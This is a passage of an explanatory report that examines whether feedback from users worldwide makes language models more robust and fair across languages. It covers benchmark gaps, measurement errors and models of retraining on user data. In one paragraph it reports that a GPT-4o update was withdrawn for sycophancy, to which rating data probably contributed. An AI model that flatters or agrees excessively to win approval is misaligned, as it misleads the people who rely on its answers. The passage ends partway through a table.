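# Does feedback from users around the world make AI models more robust and fair across regions and languages?

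## What the claim says and how feedback reaches a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people write to them in many languages, but the models work better in some languages than in others. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that around 1,500 of them have easily available data. A language with little digital text or labelled data is called a low-resource language, however many people speak it.

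Developers often present wide release as one way to make models more robust and fair. People give feedback in the course of ordinary use when they rate a model's answers, correct them, complain or stop using it. The claim is that feedback from a large and varied public exposes failures that laboratory testing misses, and that the developer can then make the model work better for everyone.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this idea "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each one. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), describes the company as "deploying systems iteratively, and learning from their interactions with the world". He traces the strategy to GPT-2, an early model that the company hesitated to release in full because of a worry he now considers misplaced. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*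 argues that if AI arrives as gradually more useful systems, the way to make the next one safe and beneficial is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, criticised that post, accusing OpenAI of rewriting its own history and of leaning towards release unless the evidence of immediate danger was incontrovertible (Fortune, 2025).

The case for learning from use is that people use a model in many different ways. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's written rules for model behaviour, says that real usage contains "edge cases that only show up at scale". OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says the company refines those rules using what its teams hear from people around the world. After an international tour, OpenAI also promised in *Insights from global conversations* to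 improve performance in languages other than English.

SE-ML's engineering guide *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models* comes closer to a promise of fairness than Altman's essay does. It recommends collecting user feedback to find biases and culturally specific problems that automated monitoring misses, and it advises developers to prioritize reports from the groups a model serves worst. Altman's essay contains no such commitment, and without one, a company could learn a great deal from users around the world and still use most of it to improve the model for those it already serves well.

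Sofia Olofsson, a United Nations programme officer writing in a personal capacity, doubts that wider language coverage amounts to inclusion. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, describes a "dataset fallacy", the assumption that a community is included once its language appears in the training data. Speakers usually have little say in how developers collect that data, what counts as a working system, or what happens when it fails. Part of this argument is about power, and accuracy scores cannot settle it because a community might receive an excellent model and have no control over it. Olofsson also makes a testable prediction that systems judged by coverage will fail in health, justice and public services, where language matters most.

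### Five links between release and a narrower gap

For wide release to make a model fairer across languages and regions, five things must all happen:

1. People in a region use the model.
2. They meet its failures.
3. They report those failures in a form the developer can use.
4. The developer acts on the reports.
5. The fix narrows the gap between these users and the ones the model already serves well.

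Modest disadvantages at each link compound. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of the English failures that reach each of the first four links get through it. About 41% of English failures then end in a fix. If only half get through each link in another language, about 6% of failures in that language end in a fix.

ChatGPT's feedback tools are inside the product, so people can rate an answer only after asking for one, as Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) point out in *Constraining Participation*, a study of the interface. People with poor internet access or little digital experience may therefore be underrepresented in the data. Price can also keep people away. A model reads text in small chunks called tokens, and Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needs many more of them to represent the same content in many non-Latin scripts, which raises the cost of processing it.

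People can use a model without meeting its failures, because they work around bad tools. In a survey described in Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), many users reported having to switch from their primary language to English. A Yoruba speaker who does this is testing the model's English, so the conversation won't show its weakness in Yoruba.

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), working with the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that eight had no feedback tool. Forms with categories to tick always covered qualities such as relevance and accuracy, but only sometimes covered bias, harm or offensive content. A thumbs-down alone records that something went wrong but not what. When the researchers tested a prototype with eBay users, people disagreed about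 whether the thumbs referred to the answer on the screen or to the feature as a whole.

Most people still give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without a comment. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% had given a thumbs rating and 29% had written a comment. The sample was not representative, and the paid respondents all reported being fluent in English. Frik and colleagues also looked only at products available in English. Both studies probably cover the settings where reporting is easiest.

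Ratings and written complaints are explicit feedback, which people give deliberately. Developers can also infer implicit feedback from behaviour, for instance when someone rephrases a question three times. Implicit feedback helps with the shortage of reports because users don't have to find a button, but a rephrased question is harder to interpret than a complaint. It also raises an ethical objection. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing" and observe that users improve these systems through work that is often unpaid, unacknowledged and even unconscious. Users who do this work unconsciously are not participating by the standard of *Power to the People* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, because participating "requires knowing that one is participating". This objection concerns what developers owe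 their users, and feedback given unknowingly may still improve a model.

Recruited feedback comes from people whom a developer or researcher has asked or paid to rate, compare or test a model. A developer can recruit Yoruba speakers, for example, instead of waiting for them to send feedback. User feedback comes from real tasks and costs little to collect, and Frik and colleagues call it potentially more representative than the judgements of trained annotators. That is true only if the people who send it resemble the people who use, or would like to use, the product.

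Collecting feedback from recruited contributors can also be difficult. Peppin and colleagues report that in Aya, a volunteer project to build data and models for 101 languages, power cuts shortened meetings, and the Burmese group, which had started with 35 motivated volunteers, dwindled when civil war broke out. Even when recruited feedback improves a model, the improvement is at best indirect evidence that wide release helps, because a company can hire testers in Lagos without releasing anything to the public.

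### How a developer turns feedback into a changed model

Training begins with bulk text. The model predicts the next token, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. The model gets little practice in languages with little text. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings to shape how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

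Some of those scores come from a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference comparison. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and in the usual formulation it treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

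Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to best fit all the recorded choices together. If one comparison in a thousand involves Yoruba, Yoruba speakers have very little influence on the result unless the developer gives their choices more weight.

User feedback can enter this process through the reward signals. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI trained reward models on ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with further labelled comparisons, which made GPT-4 less likely to make things up than its predecessor. Feedback can also introduce faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, to which thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed.

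A developer can also turn a complaint into new training examples. *Sunflower* (2025) describes a project to build models for Ugandan languages. Volunteer speakers, testing online and in person, found that the model sometimes replied in the wrong language. When asked something in Dopadhola, for which it had little training data, it sometimes answered in Acholi, a related language for which it had more. The developers created additional training data, such as extra examples of instructions, to address problems the testers reported. These testers were recruited, but developers could use complaints from ordinary users in the same way.

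The complaint can also become a test question, which the developer runs on later versions of the model to check whether the fault has returned. A training example, by contrast, only nudges the next version and may have no visible effect. Developers can make some repairs without training, by fixing a software bug or rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Feedback can change the written rules too. OpenAI says that many revisions of its Model Spec came from public feedback, which it gathered through forms, published criticism and consultation.

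Finally, feedback affects which version the public gets. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version, and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in aggregate. Aggregate results can hide losses for a small group. If an update raised satisfaction by 1 point for 98% of users and lowered it by 10 points for the 2% who write in another language, the average would still rise by 0.78 points. A developer who never broke the figures down by language would consider the update a success.

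Outsiders can rarely trace a complaint to a fix. Most of the feedback tools that Frik and colleagues reviewed gave no indication of what would happen to a report. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had sent written comments, about 11% had heard back from OpenAI.

### What counts as a narrower gap

Even if the developer does act, the fix may help English most. Peppin and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which developers increasingly use existing models to write training data and grade the answers of new models. Both practices work best in languages the existing models already handle well. In a low-resource language, the synthetic data is poorer and the automatic grader is less reliable, so progress is slower and harder to measure.

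Whether a model has become fairer is therefore a separate question from whether it has become better. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when inputs differ from the bulk of its training data, as they do when people write in dialect, mix two languages or ask about local matters. Fairness here means that the quality of service does not depend on a person's language, dialect or region. Measures of fairness include the performance gap, which is the difference in a model's score between two language, dialect or regional groups on comparable tasks, and worst-group performance, which is the model's score for the group it serves least well.

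An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A developer updates a model, and its accuracy on a set of questions rises from 90% to 95% in English and from 60% to 66% in Yoruba.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Yoruba accuracy (worst group) | 60% | 66% |
| Performance gap | 30 points | 29 points |
| English errors per 100 questions | 10 | 5 |
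| Yoruba errors per 100 questions | 40 | 34 |
| Yoruba errors for each English error | 4 | 6.8 |

The update improved accuracy for both groups and narrowed the gap between them by one percentage point. But it removed half of the English errors and only 15% of the Yoruba ones, so Yoruba speakers went from encountering four times as many errors as English speakers to almost seven times as many. Yoruba accuracy would have had to reach 80% to keep the ratio at four.

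All of these figures are correct, so whether feedback made this model fairer depends on the measure chosen. A clinic in Ibadan deciding whether to rely on the model should look mostly at its accuracy in Yoruba, where it still gets a third of the questions wrong. The share of errors removed is more useful for judging whether the developer's work reaches both groups. The gap alone can also mislead in the other direction. If English accuracy had dropped from 90% to 85% while Yoruba accuracy stayed at 60%, the gap would have shrunk by five points without helping any Yoruba speakers.

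## How large the gaps between languages and regions are, and whether they are shrinking

Researchers usually measure gaps between languages by translating one exam into many languages and comparing a model's scores. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new Claude model, describing how the company tested it. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that output quality "varies by language" and reports results on two multilingual exams, Global-MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and MILU (an exam for Indian languages). AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles published scores, lists Fable 5.1 at 94% on Global-MMLU across 42 languages. That average could hide large gaps, since a model that scored 95% in forty of the languages and 74% in the other two would also average 94%.

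*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) found no multilingual results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4. It adds that the multilingual tests developers do report for their most capable models consist mostly of single questions about general knowledge. Such tests are a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by operating software.

### Agents in widely spoken languages

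Caciolai and colleagues at Meta built their test from GAIA2, an English benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone containing an invented person's emails and calendar. The agent receives a request, and a program compares its actions with the correct ones, while a second language model judges free text such as the agent's final answer. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests and the phone's contents into Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

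| Model | Tasks solved in English | Average of the ten other languages | Gap in points | Failures in other languages for each English failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 1.3 |
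| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 1.4 |

Every model did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. Opus 4.7 had one of the smallest gaps in points but the highest ratio of failures outside English to failures in English, because it failed so rarely in English. It also solved more tasks in the other ten languages than any other model solved in English, so it is probably still the best choice for people who work in those languages.

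Counting the best of three attempts understates the gap most users would see with Opus 4.7, because they normally ask once. The gap is 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 when the agent has to succeed all three times. Opus 4.7 can do most of the tasks in other languages, but less reliably.

The losses were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. These languages have well over a billion speakers between them, and Japanese has a great deal of digital text, so having many potential users has not been enough to close the gap. Script is part of the explanation, as the researchers found that agents sometimes did not account for the different forms a name can take across writing systems when they looked something up.

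Outside English, the three agents that the researchers examined closely also spent a larger share of their actions looking things up and a smaller share making changes. Almost all the extra failures came from taking the wrong number of actions or giving a poor written reply, while mistakes about quantities and categories were about as common as in English. Grammar may explain some of the failures. Linguists who read the records found that the Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian requests lacked the articles and plural markings that show in English whether to act on one item or several. The agents then did too much. A fluent Chinese speaker might have phrased the request more precisely than the machine translation did, so it isn't clear whether the model or the test is at fault.

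These scores are probably out of date, because they describe models from earlier in 2026 and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced stronger ones in November. But extra reasoning alone is unlikely to have removed the gap. In a smaller trial, Caciolai and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort to the highest setting they tested, and the gap barely changed.

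### Languages with little text

Unlike those ten languages, Hausa and Quechua have little digital text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested translation directly for languages like these. Each model translated 200 English passages, including research abstracts and slang, through a chain of four languages and back into English. The African chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Another language model compared the final English version with the original, deducting 1 point for a slight awkwardness, 5 for a significant change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. A passage needed 80 points to pass.

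Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time on three chains of well-resourced languages from East Asia, Central Europe and the Near East, but only 59% of the time on the African and South American chains. The next-best model on those chains passed 32% of the time, and 16 of the 22 model versions passed less than 10% of the time.

A chain exaggerates a model's weakness in any one language, because one bad step spoils the result. A model that kept the meaning nine times in ten at each of the five steps would pass about 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored the same, so its performance looks fairly good. But a model that passes 1% of the time either loses the meaning at most of the steps or fails almost completely in at least one language, and speakers of that language would have little use for it.

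The researchers support their test by comparing it with LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.94. But the comparison covered six model versions and seven well-resourced languages, so it doesn't show that the test predicts what Guarani speakers would think of a model.

Different models tend to do worst in the same languages. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models from four developers on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. When languages were ranked from easiest to hardest for each model, agreement between the rankings was about 0.75 on a typical benchmark, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Models also did better in languages with more data. Across the five tiers of a standard classification based on how much data languages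 have, average scores rose at every step, from 0.42 in the lowest tier to 0.70 in the highest. These raw averages are not exactly comparable because the benchmarks cover different languages, but the tiers kept their order when the researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale.

### How much of a gap is measurement error

Some published gaps come largely from mistakes in the test. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, which consists of 250 school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. On the original version, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. This 17.6-point gap is strange for a language with as much text as French, and it was wider than the gap for Swahili.

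Part of the problem was the program that read the models' answers, which expected English punctuation and misread a French answer that wrote two thousand as 2.000. Fixing it raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. The researchers also found faulty translations, including a German question that asked how many girls were in the girl scouts when the English asked how many were not. Correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. The English score also rose slightly, because some of the original questions had been unclear. The final gap was 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

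The Bengali results were even more misleading. Google's Gemma 3 27B often answered in Bengali numerals, which is reasonable for questions asked in Bengali. The scoring program did not convert them, and the model scored 45.2%. With both repairs, it scored 91.2%.

Some gaps remained on the corrected test. GPT OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili, and Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% and 85.2%. Small models are cheaper to run, so they may be the most affordable for people in poorer countries.

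The correction method is probably biased towards finding no gap. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most strong models had failed, translated those again with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked whether models could now solve them. If the models still failed a question, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the original. This could have removed a Telugu sentence that was correct but hard for a model to follow. The strongest models also now answer nearly every question on this test correctly in every language, which leaves little room for a gap to show. The researchers warn that harder tests might still reveal large differences.

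In their harder test, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Opus 4.7's gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the checking program. If those shares apply to its 14-point gap on single attempts, about 8 points are due to the model. In one example of a translation defect, an English request concerned events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. Opus 4.7 failed every attempt in those three languages and succeeded every time in English and Indonesian. A language model classified the failures by cause, but five people who reviewed 140 of its decisions agreed with 91% of them.

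Translated exams can also make a gap look too small, because everyone gets the same questions, usually ones first written in English. A model could do equally well on the English and Swahili versions and still not know how to register land in Kenya. In some subjects, the right answer also changes from place to place. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where the recommended drug can differ by region, and uses maths to avoid this problem.

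INCLUDE, another multiple-choice exam, uses questions that originated in each region instead of translations. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that it mostly measures how many facts a model knows. When they sorted one large model's errors, over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese came from missing or wrong knowledge, not from misunderstanding the question. This is a persuasive criticism of INCLUDE as a test of language, but missing local knowledge is part of what a test of regional fairness should find. A person in Dhaka who gets a wrong answer about a local matter has received worse service than someone in London, even if the model's Bengali was good.

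Scores on local exams are hard to compare across regions. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that if the German questions are about driving licences and the French ones are about something else, a difference in scores may only mean that one subject is harder. INCLUDE therefore doesn't directly measure gaps between regions. It is better suited to tracking whether a model improves in one place over time.

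### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Finding a trend requires comparing successive models of about the same size on the same test. Comparing a small old model with a large new one mixes progress over time with the effect of size. Skorobogat and colleagues do not analyse trends, but their results include two pairs of models that come close to meeting this requirement. One pair is Google's Gemma 3 27B and its successor, Gemma 4 31B. The other is Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The table gives the share of passages that survived the round trip.

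| Languages in the chain | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Failures removed | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-35B | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well resourced | 72.7% | 89.0% | 60% | 42.3% | 63.8% | 37% |
| Medium resourced | 52.3% | 81.3% | 61% | 11.5% | 32.5% | 24% |
| Low resourced | 1.0% | 32.0% | 31% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1% |

Speakers of the medium-resourced languages, which include Tamil, Bengali, Thai and Icelandic, gained a lot from Gemma 4. The gap between their chains and the well-resourced chains fell from about 20 points to 8, and the new model removed the same share of failures in both groups. The gap between the low-resourced and well-resourced chains fell from 72 points to 57, although the new model removed only half as large a share of failures in the low-resourced chains.

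The newer Qwen model was better almost everywhere, but the low-resourced chains gained almost nothing, and the gap between them and the well-resourced chains grew from 42 points to 63. The older model, Qwen3-30B, had a smaller gap partly because it was poor at translating in general.

Two pairs are too few to show a general trend, and the models in each pair are not exactly the same size. Results for larger Qwen models fall somewhere in between. Qwen3-235B passed 0.2% of the low-resourced round trips and Qwen3.5-397B passed 18.2%, while the gap with the well-resourced chains stayed at a little under 70 points. Because Qwen3.5-397B is also much bigger, its improvement is weaker evidence of progress at a given size.

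The results for maths and agents suggest that the gaps between languages may depend on how difficult the task is for models. When MGSM appeared in 2022, the best model averaged 55% on it across languages, and Peter and colleagues report that recent models average above 90%. The strongest models have almost no gap left between languages on this test. On agent tasks, where even English scores are well below the maximum, the gaps are still around 10 points or more. If this pattern is general, speakers of other languages do catch up on any particular task, but by then English speakers are using models for harder ones. The gap would then be smaller for someone who uses a model for school arithmetic than for someone who uses it to run a business.

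A shrinking gap on an old test would also be weak evidence of fairness. Once a model gets 99% of the English questions right, its English score can hardly rise, so almost any improvement in another language narrows the gap.

### What could be narrowing them

Benchmark scores can show that the gap between two languages has shrunk, but not why. If the gap between English and Yoruba halves from one model to the next, the developer may have found more Yoruba text, trained a larger model, paid Yoruba speakers to write examples, or fixed problems Yoruba-speaking users complained about. The gap may also have shrunk without any work on Yoruba, through cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another.

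Enevoldsen and colleagues investigated which factors predict a model's score in a language. Native speakers, helped by language models, translated 100 English maths problems into 14 other languages and adapted the currencies, units and cultural references. Each problem was a template with slots for names and numbers, so the researchers could generate versions that no model had memorised. They then tested many open models and fitted a statistical model to predict the log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct.

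Model size had the largest effect on accuracy, followed by the amount of web text in the language. The text was measured by the number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. An increase of one standard deviation in web text added 0.77 to the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to take a model from 60% correct to about 76%. Letting the model reason step by step also helped. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance from English lowered the log-odds by 0.25, which would take the same model from 60% to about 54%. With these effects combined, a model with 32 billion parameters performs about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

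Larger models also had a smaller disadvantage in languages with little web text. For a model one standard deviation larger than average, the effect of web text on the log-odds fell from 0.77 to about 0.50. The researchers found no such benefit for languages whose grammar is far from English. Reasoning helped those languages only slightly, and the benefit disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Training bigger models could therefore narrow some gaps without user feedback, though probably not all of them.

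This seems to conflict with the results of Caciolai and colleagues, who ran four sizes of Qwen 3.5 on their agent tasks. The gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 percentage points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The published averages imply that the smallest model solved about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in the other languages, and the largest about 32% and 19%. For both models, the odds of success were about twice as high in English. Measured by odds, the gap was about the same in the largest model as in the smallest, which is still less encouraging than the result for maths.

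The mix of languages in the training text also appears to matter. Enevoldsen and colleagues included families of models whose developers disclose their training data. About 90% of the text behind the Olmo models is English, and their average gap between English and other languages was 41.7 points for Olmo 2 and 25.0 for Olmo 3. EuroLLM, with about 50% English, had a gap of 7.0. Apertus, with about 40%, did better in other languages than in English, but this partly reflects weak English results, since the largest Apertus model scored 23% in English when its size would have predicted 75%. These families also differ in age and post-training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Olmo's gap shrank between versions even though English remained dominant, so the language mix can't be the whole explanation.

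Transfer from English probably contributes too. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models almost always reason in English, whatever language they answer in. Across the six model versions they compared, scores on a translated maths test had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a similar test in English. A model that becomes better at maths in English will therefore look better at maths in Bengali. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' data, the best predictor of a model's score in a language was how closely its internal representation of sentences in that language matched its representation of the same sentences in English. We would expect this if much of a model's ability in other languages comes from English, but more training text in a language could also produce both the closer match and the higher score.

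Neither statistical study includes user feedback as a factor, so neither can measure its effect. Feedback could still explain some of the differences in average difficulty between languages, even though features of the languages account for 92% of them in the maths study and 79% to 92% in the work of Uppadhyay and colleagues. Languages with many web pages also tend to have many internet users, who can send feedback, so some of the apparent effect of text could be an effect of feedback, and these studies could not separate the two.

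The stable ranking of languages is better evidence against a large role for feedback. The developers in these studies have very different users. Olmo comes from a non-profit research institute and Apertus from Swiss public institutions, and neither has a chatbot with an audience close to ChatGPT's. If user complaints were the main influence on the gaps, models from developers with different users should be weak in different languages, but they are mostly weak in the same ones.

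Feedback could still matter for particular models in particular languages. The features that Enevoldsen and colleagues studied explain only 23% of the variation that remains after accounting for each model's general ability and each language's general difficulty. If a developer had worked especially hard on Estonian, the unexplained variation would include an Estonian score higher than the model's size and the language's resources predict. Several large models instead did much worse in Estonian than predicted. A benchmark can't identify the cause, which could be anything from the choice of training text to a flaw in post-training.

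Gemma 4 shows how hard it is to credit user feedback even when a gap clearly narrows. Anyone can download the Gemma models and run them on their own computer, where Google doesn't see the conversations or receive ratings. But Google does collect ratings through its Gemini chatbot, and it may have used what it learned from them to train Gemma. Testing whether user feedback helped would require a second Gemma 4 of the same size, trained on the same text and paid examples but without data from users.

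## What mathematical models of retraining on user data predict

Mathematical models can isolate the effect of user feedback because the theorist decides what else happens. Benchmarks measure that effect together with everything else a developer does. The theorist sets rules for how people react to errors and how the developer retrains the system, then works out the consequences. The results apply to a real chatbot only to the extent that its users and developer behave as the rules assume.

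### People who leave stop supplying data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a service, such as a speech recogniser, that several groups of people use. The groups might be speakers with different accents, and the company doesn't know who belongs to which. Each round has four steps:

1. The company trains the system to minimise the average error on data from its current users.
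2. Each group experiences its own average error, or risk, *R*.
3. A fraction ν(*R*) of the group stays. This retention function falls as the error rises.
4. A fixed number of new people, *b*, join the group.

If λ(t) is the expected number of users in a group in round t, then

λ(t+1) = λ(t) · ν(R) + b.

The simplest retention function is ν(R) = 1 − R, which means that a 10% error rate drives away 10% of a group's users each round. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each, 1,000 new people join each group every round, and the error rates stay at 10% for the first group and 30% for the second. After one round the groups have 1,900 and 1,700 users, and after two rounds they have 2,710 and 2,190. A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive, which happens at b/R users, where b is the number of new users per round. The first group settles at 10,000 users and the second at 3,333.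 The second group then supplies a quarter of the data, even though equal numbers of people try the service.

Because each group settles at b/R users, the groups' relative sizes depend on the ratio of their error rates, not on the gap in percentage points. In the earlier invented example, a model update cut English errors from 10% to 5% and Yoruba errors from 40% to 34%, which narrowed the gap by one point. With 1,000 arrivals per round in each language, English-speaking users would eventually increase from 10,000 to 20,000 and Yoruba-speaking users from 2,500 to 2,941. Yoruba speakers' share of the data would therefore drop from 20% to 13%, even though the model had improved for them and attracted more of them.

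So far the error rates have been fixed, but in the full theory they depend on who uses the service, because a company that minimises average error gives a larger group more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups of points on a plane, which the system had to sort into two classes with a straight line. One line worked well for both groups, but the best line for one group alone did no better than chance on the other.

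Both groups began with 1,000 users and similar, high accuracy, and each gained 1,000 new users per round. Chance fluctuations then left one group with slightly fewer users. The retrained line fit that group slightly less well, so more of its members left, and the next line fit it even less well. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group. A group can't vanish entirely, because the update rule adds new users to it every round.

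Whether an equal split survives such fluctuations depends on how much the groups' interests conflict and how strongly people react to errors. Suppose two equal groups both have an error rate of 20%, and retention is again 1 − R. Under Hashimoto and colleagues' condition, the equal split is unstable if a group's error rises by more than 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point its share of the data falls. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold is only 0.1 points, because people stay longer with a better system, which gives small differences in error more time to accumulate.

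If people never leave, however bad the service is, the loop can't start. This may be nearly true of people whose bank or clinic offers help only through a chatbot. But stability here only means that the gap between the groups' shares of the data doesn't grow. A group that can't leave could face a 30% error rate indefinitely, with no drop in users to alert the company.

### Training for the people a system serves worst

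As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization. Instead of the average error over its current users, the company minimises the highest average error that could result if the mix of users changed by up to a set amount. The training procedure ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the others by the square of the excess. Training therefore concentrates on the users the system serves worst, and the company doesn't need to know which groups they belong to. In the simulation with two groups, this method kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when one group made up 1% of the data, the system classified about 75% of that group's points correctly.

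The researchers also tested the method with people, using a simple autocomplete system. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in either African-American or Standard American English with the system's help. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. The researchers planned for 1,000 responses.

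The researchers used the answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of people who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Under the update rule, that increase in retention would double the eventual number of these users, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the number who arrive each round. Median satisfaction and retention both fell slightly for Standard American English.

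The experiment combined feedback from recruited workers with a simulation, so it doesn't show that real users left or that their leaving made a product worse. The researchers assigned the tweets, so a worker could have been judging how well the system handled a dialect they didn't speak. Saying yes to a survey question is also much easier than continuing to use a product. The experiment does support one step in the theory, that a different training objective can change how willing people are to stay.

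Robust optimization has drawbacks besides slightly worse performance for the majority. The company must decide in advance how small a group it wants to protect. To cover a group with share α, it has to guard against changes in the mix of users up to a distance of (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group with 20% of the data and 9,801 for a group with 1%. At such distances, the method may focus on the users with the highest losses in a group that is already well served. Spam and deliberate attacks also produce high losses, so the method can give them extra weight as if they came from a neglected minority. For languages, the company can avoid some of these problems by identifying the language of each conversation and giving the neglected ones more weight, but dialects and regions are harder to identify.

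Keeping a group also requires knowing why its members leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2019) compared several fairness rules for a system that accepts or rejects people from two groups. When errors drove people away, equalising the groups' error rates kept each group's share in line with its share of newcomers. Under rules that instead applied the same cut-off to both groups, accepted equal proportions of them, or equalised their false-positive rates, a group whose share began to shrink kept shrinking. In some simulations, the group with more newcomers still ended up as a small minority.

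The right rule would be different if people left for another reason, such as having their loan applications rejected. Swahili speakers, for example, might stop using a chatbot because it makes mistakes or because it costs too much. Equal accuracy would help keep them only in the first case.

Hashimoto and colleagues model a single service. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models people moving between several services, each of which retrains on its current users. In every outcome that the system returns to after a small disturbance, each group uses only one service. Having more services tends to lower the total error. Speakers who leave a global chatbot can therefore make a regional one better.

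But total error can be low even when one small group is served badly. The theory also assumes no more services than groups, so some groups may have to share a service with a larger one. Competition helps Hausa speakers only if some rival works well enough in Hausa to attract them. The chatbot they leave may get worse for the Hausa speakers who remain.

### How pooled preferences favour the majority

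Feedback can favour the majority even if nobody leaves. Suppose a question has two possible answers, x and y, 90% of users prefer x, 10% prefer y, and everyone sends feedback equally often. The reward model described earlier fits these choices best when x scores 2.2 points more than y, since 1/(1 + e^−2.2) is about 0.9. The developer's estimate of the share who prefer x has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 0.6 points with 10,000. More data in the same proportions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't help people who prefer y. Unless something restrains it, reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot to give everyone x every time.

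*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups' pooled comparisons and tested how often it picked the answer each group preferred. The last column of the table weights the two results by group size.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Weighted accuracy |
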